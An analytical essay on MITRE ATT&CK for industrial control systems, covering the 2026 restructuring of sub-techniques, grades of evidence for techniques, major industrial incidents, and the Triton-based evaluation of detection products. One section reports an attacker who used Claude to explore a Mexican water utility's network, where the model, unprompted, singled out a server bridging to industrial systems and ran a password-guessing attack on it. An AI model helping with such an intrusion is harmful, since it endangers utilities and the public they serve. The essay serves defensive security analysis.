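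LIFARS's *MITRE ATT&CK v9 is out and includes ATT&CK for Containers* (2021) reports that Jen Burns, an engineer at MITRE, found that the vast majority of attacks inside containers led to cryptocurrency mining. Miners use a lot of computing power, which makes them fairly easy to notice, so a matrix based on reported attacks may cover them better than intruders who quietly copy data.

### Sub-techniques reach industrial systems

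Before adopting sub-techniques in Enterprise, MITRE tested them in a trial version. For about three months from March 2020, it kept this version, with 260 sub-techniques, on a separate site so that users could comment and plan for the change.

Donohue, Nickels and Graeber, writing for the security company Red Canary, explain that, for people who build detections, sub-techniques made claims to detect a technique easier to check. Previously, DLL Search Order Hijacking, a way of making Windows load a malicious file, covered one narrow behaviour and Process Injection covered many, but each counted as one technique. A claim to detect one technique could therefore involve very different amounts of work. Nickels had also co-written MITRE's design paper, but the problem is clear without relying on her judgement.

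The ICS matrix had no sub-techniques until April 2026. This long delay probably did less harm than it would have in Enterprise, because ICS had far fewer techniques to organise.

MITRE's *April 2026 ICS Updates* (2026) contains 18 sub-techniques. Nine replaced existing techniques, which MITRE revoked, and the other nine were new. MITRE created five parent techniques for some of these and placed the rest under three techniques it already had. One of the three, Remote System Discovery, now has separate sub-techniques for scanning for open ports and for sending a message to every device on a network and waiting for replies. By October 2026 the ICS matrix had 26 sub-techniques.

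### Two firmware entries under one parent

An attacker who replaces a controller's firmware can change how the controller behaves at a very basic level. MITRE's *System Firmware* (2020) covers a device's main firmware, while MITRE's *Module Firmware* (2020) covers the firmware of plug-in parts such as an Ethernet card, which may have its own processor, memory and operating system.

MITRE described Module Firmware as similar to System Firmware. System Firmware listed all 12 of Module Firmware's preventive measures and one more, updating software, and the detection advice was almost identical. But the techniques targeted different equipment, and a module might lack the main device's capabilities or its checks on new firmware. This difference was too small to justify two techniques, judging by Strom and colleagues' questions. In April 2026 MITRE made both into sub-techniques of a new parent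 technique, Modify Firmware.

MITRE could have merged Module Firmware and System Firmware completely. The best reason for keeping two sub-techniques is that defenders can look for different signs of each, although MITRE made this clear only after the merger. MITRE's *Detection of Module Firmware* (2025), revised in May 2026, recommends watching for a command that writes firmware to a particular slot in a controller, which distinguishes a change to a module from an update to the main processor. For System Firmware, MITRE describes a device that enters update mode, receives a large transfer from an unapproved computer, restarts, and then has firmware that doesn't match the authorised version. Engineers make legitimate firmware updates, so in both cases defenders also have to check the maintenance records.

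There is more evidence for System Firmware than for Module Firmware. The old Module Firmware entry describes what an attacker could do from an Ethernet card, such as delaying an attack until a particularly damaging moment, but it has no procedure examples. System Firmware had three, and MITRE has added a fourth from the 2025 attacks in Poland. The attackers corrupted the firmware of remote terminal units, devices that connect field equipment to a control centre, so that the units kept restarting.

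The new parent also needs some correction. MITRE's *Modify Firmware* (2026) lists the same four kinds of equipment as the old Module Firmware entry, although System Firmware covers ten, including firewalls and switches. A defender who reads only the parent could conclude that the technique doesn't concern network equipment. The entry also omits the advice to update software. This looks like an oversight, because under the design paper's rules a parent takes on the preventive measures of its sub-techniques.

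### What the merger costs existing users

Suppose a plant's security team had labelled its incident reports and detection rules with the old firmware entries, T0857 and T0839, which are now T1693.001 and T1693.002. The team can convert these labels with a short program because MITRE named a replacement for each revoked entry. D3 Security notes that MITRE published a crosswalk, a table that matches old entries with new ones. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also publishes detailed comparisons of ATT&CK versions.

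The plant's coverage charts will still change. In March 2020, Armis (2020), a security company, listed Module Firmware under Persistence and Impair Process Control. ATT&CK has also placed it under Inhibit Response Function since April 2026, so a team that can detect it may appear to have gained coverage in a third column. The team's total number of covered techniques may fall, because two techniques have become one technique with two sub-techniques. Neither change affects how well the plant can defend itself.

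Other tools also need updating, including MITRE's own. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, has two pages for the same technique, both titled *Module Firmware*. The page for the old identifier has a graph of related entries, while the one for the new identifier has only a request for readers to contribute links. Anyone who switches to the new identifier before D3FEND has those links loses the connection to its defensive advice.

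Dividing an existing technique into sub-techniques can create more work than moving one. If an old report is filed under Remote System Discovery, an analyst has to reread it to choose among the new sub-techniques, because this can't be automated. If the report lacks enough detail, MITRE's rule is to leave the example under the parent technique.

Enterprise users faced similar work in the same release. MITRE merged Impair Defenses and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, then gave the remaining sub-techniques new identifiers. Elastic tells its customers to review every rule, exception and dashboard that refers to the old entries. If they overlook a dashboard, a working defence can appear to be missing.

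### Signs of the wrong level of detail

Near-duplic  techniques are the easiest problem to spot, because analysts keep recording one action twice. The 2026 rewrite of ICS reduced the number of overlapping entries at the top level, but one pair remains. MITRE divides *Block Communications* by connection type (serial, Ethernet or Wi-Fi) and *Block Operational Technology Message* by what the message does, such as giving a command or reporting a reading, but it describes the methods behind both in much the same words. Industroyer's takeover of the serial ports therefore still fits three sub-techniques, one for the connection and two for the messages.

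The distinction is useful when an attacker blocks only some messages. For example, an attacker who blocks commands but lets reports through leaves the operators with a working display but no control over the equipment. An analyst could reduce the duplication by using the message entries only for such cases and recording a completely blocked connection once.

An entry may be too broad if defenders can detect one form of the behaviour and still miss most of the others, as with Process Injection before 2020. But a long list of variants is not enough to justify a split. Strom and colleagues point out that a defender may record every use of ipconfig and still miss an attacker who gets the same information through PowerShell, another built-in Windows tool. Separate entries for every command would soon make the matrix unmanageable, so they advise defenders to state which procedures their detection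 covers. Splitting an entry makes more sense when groups of variants need clearly different data or preventive measures.

Entries tied to one product are harder to judge, because some behaviours do depend on the product. Rundll32, a Windows program that attackers use to run malicious code, has its own sub-technique, and the name is justified because the method depends on that program. "Kubernetes CronJob" was too narrow, since other software can also schedule containers, and the Center replaced it with "Container Orchestration Job". A simple test is to substitute a competitor's product. If the description is still true, the product name belongs in an example.

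Details about particular systems can also go into the detection advice. ATT&CK's analytics describe what to look for in particular kinds of data. Between April and October 2026, MITRE increased the number of ICS analytics from 96 to 302, while the number of sub-techniques rose by only eight. System Firmware now has four analytics, including one for the Linux computers that engineers use to update devices. This gives defenders instructions for specific systems while leaving analysts only one entry to record.

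## Deciding what counts as evidence when few attacks are known

MITRE bases ATT&CK on what attackers do, but few attacks on industrial equipment are public, and in 2019 the same was true of attacks on cloud services. If MITRE had insisted on a published incident for every technique, its first matrices for these technologies would have been short. It also accepts weaker evidence, which requires a minimum standard for that evidence.

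### Four grades of use

Strom and colleagues list four categories of evidence that attackers use a technique but give no examples, so some of the examples here are hypothetical.

Behaviour is *reported* when a public source describes attackers using it. In November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers defaced the screens of Unitronics controllers in several industries. MITRE's entry on the attacks, *Unitronics Defacement Campaign* (2024), cites the public reports it relies on, so readers can check them.

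Behaviour is *reported, non-public* when the account of its use is private but public sources show that the technique exists. For example, a security company might find that an intruder altered a client's controller using a method already described in conference talks. The client may want to keep the incident private, but the company can still tell MITRE about the method. According to Dragos' *Mapping Industrial Cybersecurity Threats to MITRE ATT&CK for ICS* (2020), the company contributed findings from its customers and its intelligence work to the ICS matrix. Such findings could belong to this grade.

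*Underreported* behaviour is probably in use, but something prevents people from collecting or sharing the details. For example, several firms that investigate break-ins might tell MITRE that they often see attackers steal a certain kind of cloud token, but be unable to name a victim or show any records. Strom and colleagues call such evidence circumstantial and think it valuable. They point out that a firm can often describe a technique, or give figures on how common it is, without revealing anything sensitive.

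Behaviour is *unreported* when no public or private source describes an attacker using it. This grade can include behaviour that red teams have adopted from published research. Module Firmware, which has no procedure examples, probably belongs here.

MITRE uses discretion in the last two grades. It considers how credible the source is for underreported behaviour, and how useful the technique would be and how likely attackers are to adopt it for unreported behaviour. Strom and colleagues set no threshold for either. The container researchers left out CoreDNS poisoning because nobody had seen it in an attack, yet Module Firmware is in the ICS matrix without a cited attack. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as the damage that altered firmware could do in a plant. Readers can't tell whether there is, because ATT&CK entries don't label the grade of evidence.

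Even reported behaviour requires some judgement. Strom and colleagues suggest asking whether a source has been reliable before, whether other analysts respect it, whether anyone corroborates it and whether it contains spelling mistakes. A well-known security company will pass these tests more easily than a small water utility publishing its first incident report. Strom and colleagues also warn against assuming that an attacker used a technique unless the report says so or the attack could not have happened any other way. They are less strict about tactics, and let analysts consider whether a technique could plausibly serve a second goal even when no data shows it.

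MITRE has also adjusted its standard of evidence for systems with fewer reports. It usually follows well-resourced groups, but fewer reports about them cover Linux and macOS than Windows, so Strom and colleagues allow evidence about other attackers who behave similarly.

### Comparing the domains

MITRE's October 2026 release gives a rough idea of how much evidence each domain has. For each domain, the table shows the total number of groups, pieces of software and campaigns divided by the number of techniques and sub-techniques.

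| Domain | Groups + software + campaigns | Techniques + sub-techniques | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 178 + 842 + 57 = 1,077 | 227 + 479 = 706 | 1.5 |
| Mobile | 20 + 128 + 3 = 151 | 78 + 47 = 125 | 1.2 |
| ICS | 14 + 25 + 10 = 49 | 78 + 26 = 104 | 0.5 |

One entry can document many techniques, so the ICS ratio does not mean that half the techniques lack evidence. Industroyer maps to 24 ICS techniques. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks (C0063)* links one campaign to several ICS techniques, including running commands on an operator's workstation and changing the passwords of network devices to slow the victims' recovery.

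The ratio can also make the evidence look better than it is. The 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid accounts for three entries, one each for the campaign, its malware and the group behind it. MITRE also counts an entry in every domain where it applies. Across ATT&CK there are 182 groups and 61 campaigns, only four more of each than in Enterprise alone. At least ten of the 14 ICS groups and six of the ten ICS campaigns must therefore be in the Enterprise totals too, so most of the groups known to attack industrial plants are also known for attacking office networks.

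In the April 2026 release, MITRE listed 45 groups, pieces of software and campaigns for 97 ICS techniques and sub-techniques. The ratio was again about 0.5, so the evidence has grown at about the same rate as the matrix.

A better measure would be the number of ICS techniques with no procedure example, or only one. MITRE's release notes don't include that figure, although anyone with the machine-readable data could work it out. But a technique with no examples may still have been used in a real attack, because under the design paper's rules MITRE can cite an attack by an unnamed group in the technique's description instead of listing it as a procedure example.

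Evidence in ATT&CK can be thin even where there is plenty of reporting. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) found that only 53.7% of techniques appear in any group's profile. The others may have evidence from software or campaigns, but some of the gaps look like gaps in reporting. At the time, for example, ATT&CK linked only one group, APT28, to Network Denial of Service, a fairly common kind of attack.

*Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) reports that 104 techniques, 60% of those in its dataset, each appear in fewer than 5% of the groups and malware. Enterprise now has 1,020 groups and pieces of software, so a technique used by fewer than 5% of them could still have dozens of users. ICS has only 39, so such a technique could have at most one.

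### The main industrial cases

The table lists the best-known attacks that reached industrial equipment. Most details of the attacks before 2023 come from *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* and MITRE's list of campaigns.

| Year | Target | How the attackers worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Sewage system, Maroochy Shire, Australia | Stolen engineering equipment and a radio link | 800,000 litres of raw sewage released |
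| 2010 | Nuclear site, Natanz, Iran | Stuxnet, carried in on a USB drive | Up to a tenth of 9,000 centrifuges ruined |
| 2013 | Dam, New York | Remote access through a cellular modem | Information about a sluice gate exposed; the gate was offline for maintenance |
| 2014 | Steel mill, Germany | Targeted malicious email | Operators unable to shut down a blast furnace; serious damage |
| 2015 | Power grid, Ukraine | Targeted malicious email | About 225,000 customers without power for around six hours |
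| 2016 | Power grid, Ukraine | Industroyer | Power cut of about an hour |
| 2016 | Water company known as "Kemuri" | A device reachable from the internet | Amounts of treatment chemicals altered |
| 2017 | Petrochemical plant | Triton | Accidental shutdown |
| 2022 | Power utility, Ukraine | Malware and tools already on the system | Unauthorised commands sent from the utility's control system |
| 2022 | Khouzestan Steel, Iran | Third-party software | Machine damaged and molten steel spilled |
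| 2023 | Unitronics controllers in several countries | Opportunistic attacks across several industries | Controllers' screens defaced |
| 2025 | Wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant and a manufacturer, Poland | Data-wiping malware | Communication with the grid operator disrupted; power and heat supplies unaffected |
| 2026 | Water utilities, United States | Controllers reachable from the internet | Some water operations degraded |

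MITRE has campaign entries for Maroochy, the three attacks on Ukraine's power supply, Triton, Unitronics, Poland and the US water utilities.

Lists of industrial incidents are often longer than this, but many of the extra cases provide little evidence about industrial techniques. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* lists 22 incidents between 2000 and 2022 and classes 12 as indirect, meaning that attackers hit office systems and production suffered as a result. The Colonial Pipeline, for example, stopped for a week in 2021 after an attack on the company's office network. Such incidents give a plant good reason to protect its office computers, but they add evidence mainly to Enterprise.

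The remaining ten include the 2019 attack on the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, which entered through office systems and affected thousands of servers and PCs. Whether that counts as an attack on industrial equipment is debatable. Sources can also disagree on basic facts. MITRE gives the size of the Maroochy spill as 800,000 litres, while the longer list gives 265,000 gallons, about a million litres.

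Some attacks on industrial plants may never be listed because the available records don't show that an attack took place. *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (2026) points out that process data usually show an attack's effects rather than the attacker's action. A record of the level in a water tank would show that the tank overflowed, but the cause could have been an intruder, a faulty sensor or an operator's mistake. If the controller kept no record of who changed its settings, investigators may be unable to determine the cause.

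### Cloud techniques before the incident reports

In October 2019, MITRE had few public incident reports to draw on for its first cloud techniques and relied on "almost 100% community contributions for technique ideas".

A contributor's idea isn't necessarily a guess, because some contributors investigate intrusions. MITRE had also consulted incident reports when choosing the cloud platforms, so at least some reports existed. Many of the first techniques were probably in the middle two grades, known to investigators but missing from public reports. MITRE didn't publish each technique's grade, so nobody outside MITRE can confirm this.

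Better public evidence emerged in December 2020, 14 months after the cloud launch, when the SolarWinds intrusions were discovered. MITRE's summary of that campaign includes token theft and the misuse of application programming interfaces, through which programs give each other instructions. MITRE's 2019 notes had named application access tokens as a target, so its contributors seem to have focused on a relevant kind of attack. When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense later considered containers, it found more than enough public evidence for a matrix.

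Attacks on cloud services now occur even in industrial cases. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska's account of the December 2025 attacks, has a section on what the attackers did against cloud services and maps the attacks to both the Enterprise and ICS matrices.

These cases show that attackers use several of the behaviours MITRE's contributors proposed, but not how many of the 2019 techniques have since appeared in a public report. MITRE's release totals don't give that number because they count cloud campaigns and software as part of Enterprise. To find it, someone would have to check the dates and platforms in the reports cited for each cloud technique. That would also show which of the original ideas, if any, attackers have never used.

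### The intrusion at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to break into Mexican government organisations. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help with one victim, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts that the models had written.

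After entering the utility's office network, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network with industrial systems and assessed it as a valuable target, though nobody had asked it to look for industrial equipment. Claude then ran an automated password-guessing attack on the server, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

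This case is a useful test of MITRE's standard because the evidence is unusually good, but the most alarming part of the attack never happened. The intrusion into the office network clearly qualifies as reported behaviour, and so does the attempt on the server. MITRE counts techniques that attackers use even when they fail, and the Industroyer mapping includes a failed attack on protective relays.

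But guessing a password is already a technique in Enterprise, under Credential Access, a tactic that ICS doesn't have. Neither the attempt nor the server's position next to industrial equipment is evidence of a new way to attack a controller. An entry for AI-directed tampering with pumps would belong to the unreported grade, and this case would be a poor reason to add it. Dragos says the models gave the attacker no new abilities specific to industrial systems. The models made familiar methods faster and helped an attacker with no apparent knowledge of industrial equipment recognise it.

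ATT&CK has no obvious way to record that difference in speed. Password guessing is the same technique whether a person compiles the list in a week or a model does it in minutes. But a faster attacker gives defenders less time between a break-in at the office and an attempt on the plant. This detail fits better in a procedure example or a campaign description than in a new technique.

In October 2026, MITRE added a campaign for the Mexican breach, along with Enterprise techniques for attacks that use or target AI. It may have counted the campaign in both Enterprise and ICS. Between the April and October releases, the total number of campaigns rose by two, while the Enterprise count rose by one and the ICS count by two. The simplest explanation is that the water-utility campaign is only in ICS and the Mexican one is in both, although a change to an older campaign could produce the same figures.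 If the Mexican campaign is in ICS, the campaigns counted as ICS evidence include an intrusion that never reached a control system.

### The 2026 attacks on US water utilities

In April 2026, the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were interfering with internet-connected controllers. Their advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, describes disruption in several industries. The attackers tampered with the files that hold controllers' programs and changed the data on operators' screens.

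The agencies updated the advisory on 22 July. The update added controllers from Schneider Electric and Siemens to those from Rockwell Automation, and reported for the first time that attackers had stolen program files, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*. 1898 & Co.'s *Iran-Affiliated Threat Actors Targeting Critical Infrastructure Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that malicious code had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns at one confirmed victim. The security consultancy infers that the attackers wanted a physical effect, not just information.

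A larger wave followed within days. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in a joint notice that water utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, and that some had degraded water operations. By 4 August, Tenable was citing news reports of attacks in at least 12 states.

CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems targeted in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) has "utilities" in its headline, but its text refers to systems, and one utility can own several. The count shows that attackers were interested in this equipment on a large scale, but it can't be used as a count of successful attacks because targeted systems weren't necessarily compromised.

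It was also unclear who was responsible. In early August, the security company LevelBlue (2026) described at least two closely related sets of attacks and noted that officials had not confirmed who was behind the incidents in Minnesota. Later that month, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described Iran-linked groups as suspects. This uncertainty need not delay an ATT&CK entry, because MITRE can describe a campaign by unnamed "threat actors" and record what they did.

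The attacks give ATT&CK different amounts of new information:

- Entering through a controller exposed to the internet was already an ICS technique, Internet Accessible Device. The attacks show that it is common, but don't require a new entry.
- Changing a controller's settings was also an existing technique, Modify Parameter.
- Disabling alarms and shutdowns is the behaviour that MITRE created Inhibit Response Function to cover. The case supports that decision with recent evidence from an ordinary utility.
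- The theft of program files raises a harder question, because ICS has no Exfiltration tactic. If attackers copy the files straight from a controller over the internet, no office computer is involved, and the case for restoring the tactic becomes stronger.

In October, MITRE added campaign coverage of the water attacks, along with new ICS techniques for execution and for command and control. MITRE doesn't say in the release notes whether the attacks prompted the new techniques. The release came less than three months after the July wave, so a small number of well-investigated cases can change the catalogue quickly.

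Two relevant reports have appeared since the October release. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (Unit 42, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team, covers a campaign against internet-exposed industrial systems by the group behind the Unitronics defacements. On 4 December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported another round of activity. Any new behaviour in these reports can only be added in a later release.

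### Who reports attacks

To write a procedure example, an analyst finds a description of an attack in a published report, rewords it, cites the report and assigns the behaviour to a group or a piece of malware (*Attackers reveal their arsenal*, 2024). Anything the victim missed or the report omitted is therefore lost before MITRE sees it. MITRE acknowledges this limit on its campaigns page, where it describes the listed techniques as a subset of those an attacker may have used.

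Which equipment appears vulnerable also depends on what the victim and the investigators can see. In their July notice, the FBI and EPA said they had seen the latest attacks only on Rockwell controllers, but advised owners of other equipment to take similar care. The agencies' advisory had just added two more manufacturers. A matrix entry based only on the notice could have led readers to think the problem affected only one company's products.

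Evidence about industrial attacks depends particularly heavily on a few security companies. Dragos helped develop the ICS matrix and analysed the industrial side of the Mexican intrusion. It also contributed to the entry on the Polish attacks, according to MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026). *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* relies on reports from companies like Dragos to select the most common techniques. Agreement between that paper and the ICS matrix is therefore weaker support than it would be if their sources were separate.

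Dragos has useful access to incidents, and nothing in these cases suggests that it misreported them. But it sells the monitoring that it recommends after the Mexican intrusion, and it learns most about customers who can afford its services. Small utilities without a security contractor are likely to be missing from its data. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar problem in AI tools that analyse security reports. Tools that rely too heavily on a skewed set of sources can miss threats specific to one region or overestimate the risk to products that a dominant security company covers. People who build a matrix from the same reports could make the same mistakes.

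The Polish case shows the value of separate investigations. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns* lists four sources for it, from CERT Polska, Dragos and the security company ESET, which disagree about who the attackers were. Some of the reporting points to Dragonfly, which it links to Russia's domestic security service, and some attributes the destructive part to Sandworm Team, from Russian military intelligence. With only one source, MITRE's readers would have seen a confident attribution and no sign of a dispute. The disagreement has little effect on identifying the techniques, because an investigator can establish that someone wiped a workstation without knowing who did it.

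Government investigations can also provide evidence. In the water cases, US agencies worked directly with victims, some of which might never have published anything themselves.

Another possible remedy is to collect evidence without naming victims. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense runs the Sightings Ecosystem, a project in which organisations anonymously report when and where they have detected ATT&CK techniques. This could turn some private knowledge into public statistics. It can't help much with the least protected plants, which may be unable to detect a technique. It is also better at measuring known techniques than at finding behaviour that ATT&CK doesn't yet include.

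### Too few techniques or too many

If MITRE sets the standard too high, it will leave out feasible attacks until someone suffers one. MITRE counts an attempt as use, so a failed attack can still be evidence. The 2013 intrusion at the New York dam shows why it shouldn't wait for serious harm. The attacker got in through a cellular modem but could do little because the gate was offline. The intrusion was an early example of a weakness that was still common in 2026, when the systems that CISA counted were most often controllers connected directly to cellular modems.

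A strict rule that admits only attacks seen in real use would not help with an attack that nobody has tried. It would have kept malware aimed at safety systems out of the catalogue until Triton, the first known case, in 2017, although the possible consequences were already obvious. The first victim of a new technique in a plant may be someone standing near the equipment, whereas an office may lose only data that it can restore from a backup.

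Setting the standard of evidence too low also does harm, mostly to small organisations. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* warns that organisations with limited resources may be unable to defend against all 188 techniques that ATT&CK had at the time. A water utility with one part-time IT employee could defend against far fewer. If the matrix gave equal space to dozens of firmware attacks from research papers, that employee might spend a month on them while a controller remained open to the internet. LevelBlue concludes from the 2026 attacks that attackers can often cause serious disruption using only legitimate engineering software, public information and poor configuration, without advanced malware.

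Speculative entries are also hard to remove, because nobody can prove that attackers will never use a technique, and security companies may already have built detections and coverage charts around it. An omission is easier to correct, but the correction comes too late for the first victim and may come too late for other plants with the same equipment. MITRE published its entry on the Polish campaign four months after the attacks.

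The standard of evidence should therefore depend on the possible harm as well as the likelihood of an attack. If a technique could only interrupt an office service, waiting for a report of an attack is reasonable. If it could disable a safety system, a convincing demonstration on real equipment should be enough, particularly if a plant can prevent the attack cheaply. The strongest objection is that almost any attack on a plant can sound catastrophic, so people who want a technique added can always argue for an exception. MITRE could limit this by requiring the demonstration to produce the physical effect, not just gain access to a controller.

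Whatever the standard, MITRE should print the grade of evidence on each entry. It already has the four grades, and the label would take one line. A utility could then start with techniques that attackers have used, a designer of safety equipment could look at all techniques, and an analyst could count the used ones separately from the rest. Some labels would have to be vague to protect private sources, but even "non-public" would be more informative than an empty list of procedure examples.

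## Testing whether defenders can use the adapted matrix

A technique can be backed by solid evidence and still be of little use to defenders. Suppose an attacker switches a controller into the mode in which engineers change its program. Two analysts who read the incident report should both record the ICS technique Change Operating Mode, so that incidents at different plants can be compared. A defender then has to find data that would reveal the switch, such as recorded traffic to the controller. If the plant doesn't collect that data, or has no tool that can read it, comparing the matrix with the plant's defences should expose the gap.

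Analysts can get help with the mapping from a guide and from Decider, a tool for choosing techniques. CISA (2024) points readers to both in an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had infiltrated US critical infrastructure. These aids can't settle every dispute, since analysts may also interpret the facts differently, as they did over how Industroyer's operators got in. MITRE could test in a laboratory whether defenders can find the data.

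### The 2017 attack on a safety system

*An Evidence-Driven Analysis of Threat Information Sharing Challenges for Industrial Control Systems* (Hahn, Krief and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the Triton attack from MITRE's procedure examples. The attackers targeted Triconex safety controllers that protected burners and sulphur recovery units at a Saudi plant. Some sources call the plant an oil refinery and others a petrochemical plant.

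The attackers took over the Windows workstation from which engineers managed the controllers. They gave their program a file name that imitated TriStation, the engineers' software. They used TriStation's protocol to find the controllers, change their operating mode and load malicious code. The code exploited a flaw to gain higher privileges, then altered the running firmware so that the attackers could keep sending it commands.

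In SC Magazine's *ICS security evaluations may help improve detection of subtle attack clues*, Otis Alexander, who led MITRE's test, recalls that responders were confused for three months. Even the suppliers suspected faulty hardware and proposed replacing it. Alexander thinks reliable detection records would have helped them reach a firm answer sooner.

### Five products in a simulated boiler plant

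In July 2021, MITRE Engenuity, a foundation that MITRE set up to work with industry, published its first evaluation of ICS security products. Armis, Claroty, Dragos, Microsoft and Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry took part and paid for it. MITRE chose Triton for the test because it targets safety systems and there was plenty of public data about it.

Industrial Cyber's *MITRE Engenuity analyses five cybersecurity products for ability to handle Triton malware* describes the laboratory, which had real controllers, Windows computers and network equipment but a simulated boiler and burners. Each company sent a device with its product installed. All five devices received the same network traffic at the same time, and the laboratory also forwarded Windows logs to any product that could accept them.

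The attack ran for five days, according to an outline by Dragos (2021). MITRE's team moved from the office network to an engineering workstation, searched for controllers, crossed into the safety system and reprogrammed the process controller and the safety controller. On the last day it filled the boiler with fuel gas and switched on the igniter, which destroyed the imaginary plant.

MITRE divided this into 25 steps and 100 substeps, and labelled the substeps with ICS tactics and techniques. For one late substep, labelled Unauthorized Command Message, a product had to show evidence that someone was overwriting the values for the igniter and the flame sensor. The technique alone would have been too vague to score, so MITRE had to add the equipment, the protocol and the values.

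The table gives two of the four published measures, from Dragos' *A Guide to Understanding the 2021 MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations for ICS* (2021). *Visibility* counts the substeps that left any trace in the product, including raw data. *Analytic coverage* counts the substeps for which the product also gave some context, such as the tactic or technique.

| Participant | Visibility | Analytic coverage |
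|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 96 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| Dragos | 93 of 100 | 63 of 100 |
| Armis | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Claroty | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Institute for Information Industry | 72 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

MITRE declared no winner, so the companies could choose which result to advertise. *Microsoft scores highest in threat visibility coverage for MITRE ATT&CK for ICS* (pneray, 2021) led with Microsoft's 96% visibility coverage. Dragos pointed to its lead in analytic coverage, where Microsoft came fourth. Armis claimed 100% coverage of the tactics, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Armis secures 100% visibility of all OT/ICS/IT assets*. These claims can all be true. The difference between visibility and analytic coverage matters to a plant because the test produced more than a million Windows events and nearly six million network packets, and a trace that nobody has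 flagged is hard to find among them.

### What the test made easier

Peterson (2021), in *Evaluating the ICS ATT&CK Evaluations*, praised the rigour of the scenario and found the result unsurprising. The real Triton attack targeted Schneider Electric equipment, but MITRE used Rockwell Automation controllers, whose protocol is among those that detection products support best. Hahn and colleagues found no open-source tool that could read the TriStation protocol, which makes this limitation more serious. A product could do well in the laboratory and still be unable to interpret the messages that Triton sent in Saudi Arabia, unless its maker had worked out the protocol privately.

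Other choices also favoured the defenders. The companies knew the scenario in advance. MITRE's team often used its own code to send commands to the controllers, and Peterson points out that Rockwell's ordinary software would have attracted less attention. The team carried out in five days an attack that Dragos thinks would take months or years in real life. None of the published measures counted false alarms, which could overwhelm a plant with one part-time security employee.

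In a few respects the test was unfair to the products. Claroty's product examined only network traffic, so MITRE scored it on half the substeps. Dragos' product had an alert for someone scanning the network, but the laboratory's network was too small to trigger it. More worryingly, it detected that someone was forcing values on the controllers but could not always identify which values. Alexander wanted products to improve at this task of watching the process itself for anomalies. Defenders need this monitoring most to detect the tactics that MITRE created for industrial plants.

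Peterson reasonably concluded that the test removed any doubt that such products can detect known ICS attacks if skilled people run them. The test provides much less evidence about how well defenders would detect an attack on equipment that uses an obscure protocol, or how well a plant would do if it had to write its own detections from public information.

### Too little detail to build a detection

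Hahn and colleagues, a team that includes MITRE staff, asked whether the information in ATT&CK for ICS would let a plant's staff build a detection or load one into their tools. They first went through the entries for Stuxnet, Industroyer and Triton by hand. They then gave OpenAI's o3-mini language model all 196 procedure examples for 22 families of malware and had it extract every *observable*, a piece of data that might reveal the attack, such as a file name or a command. They checked the results and corrected 103 of the 361 observables.

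Only 87 of the 361 observables, about 24%, were specific enough for a detection rule. The researchers also found that the STIX exchange format could fully express 101 of the 361, partly express 191 and not express 69 at all. More than half of the 87 usable observables fell into the last two groups, so a plant that found something useful might be unable to share it in a form another plant's tools could read.

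The study identifies four obstacles.

- **The exchange format was made for office computers.** STIX has objects for files and network addresses but none for a controller's program or for a tag, the name that an industrial system gives to one value. Industroyer searched for tags such as ctlSelOn, which would make a precise warning sign.
- **Some technology is proprietary and undocumented.** Triton's change of operating mode was a message in a protocol that Schneider Electric had not published. A defender may know exactly which technique to look for and still be unable to pick it out of the traffic.
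- **Advisories about software flaws lack detail.** Of nine advisories on flaws that attackers had exploited, two came with a detection rule. Plants often can't install a fix quickly, so for a time detection may be all they have.
- **Reports of attacks are thin.** In the three cases that the researchers examined by hand, at least 44 of 51 procedure examples had too little detail for a detection.

The researchers don't blame the people who write the reports, because victims may have had no equipment to record the evidence and investigators often know little about a manufacturer's technology.

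The fourth finding needs some caution, because the language model read MITRE's short summaries rather than the reports they cite. A report might list a file's digital fingerprint in an appendix that MITRE had no reason to copy. The figure of 24% therefore describes what a defender gets from ATT&CK alone, and the full reports may offer more. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the nine protocols lack a public tool for reading them, giving two in its text and four in its table and summary. Both counts include TriStation and PCOM, which Unitronics controllers use, and attackers have targeted equipment that uses each protocol.

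### Starting from the equipment

MITRE has since made two changes that help with parts of this. One was to add separate entries for ICS assets in version 14 of ATT&CK, released in October 2023, according to Industrial Cyber's *MITRE ATT&CK v14 introduces detection enhancements, ICS assets, mobile structured detections*. An engineer can start from the plant's inventory, look up each type of device and find the techniques that apply to it. If the plant has no safety controllers, the engineer can set aside the techniques that affect only them, which gives a more accurate measure of the plant's gaps than a percentage of the whole matrix.

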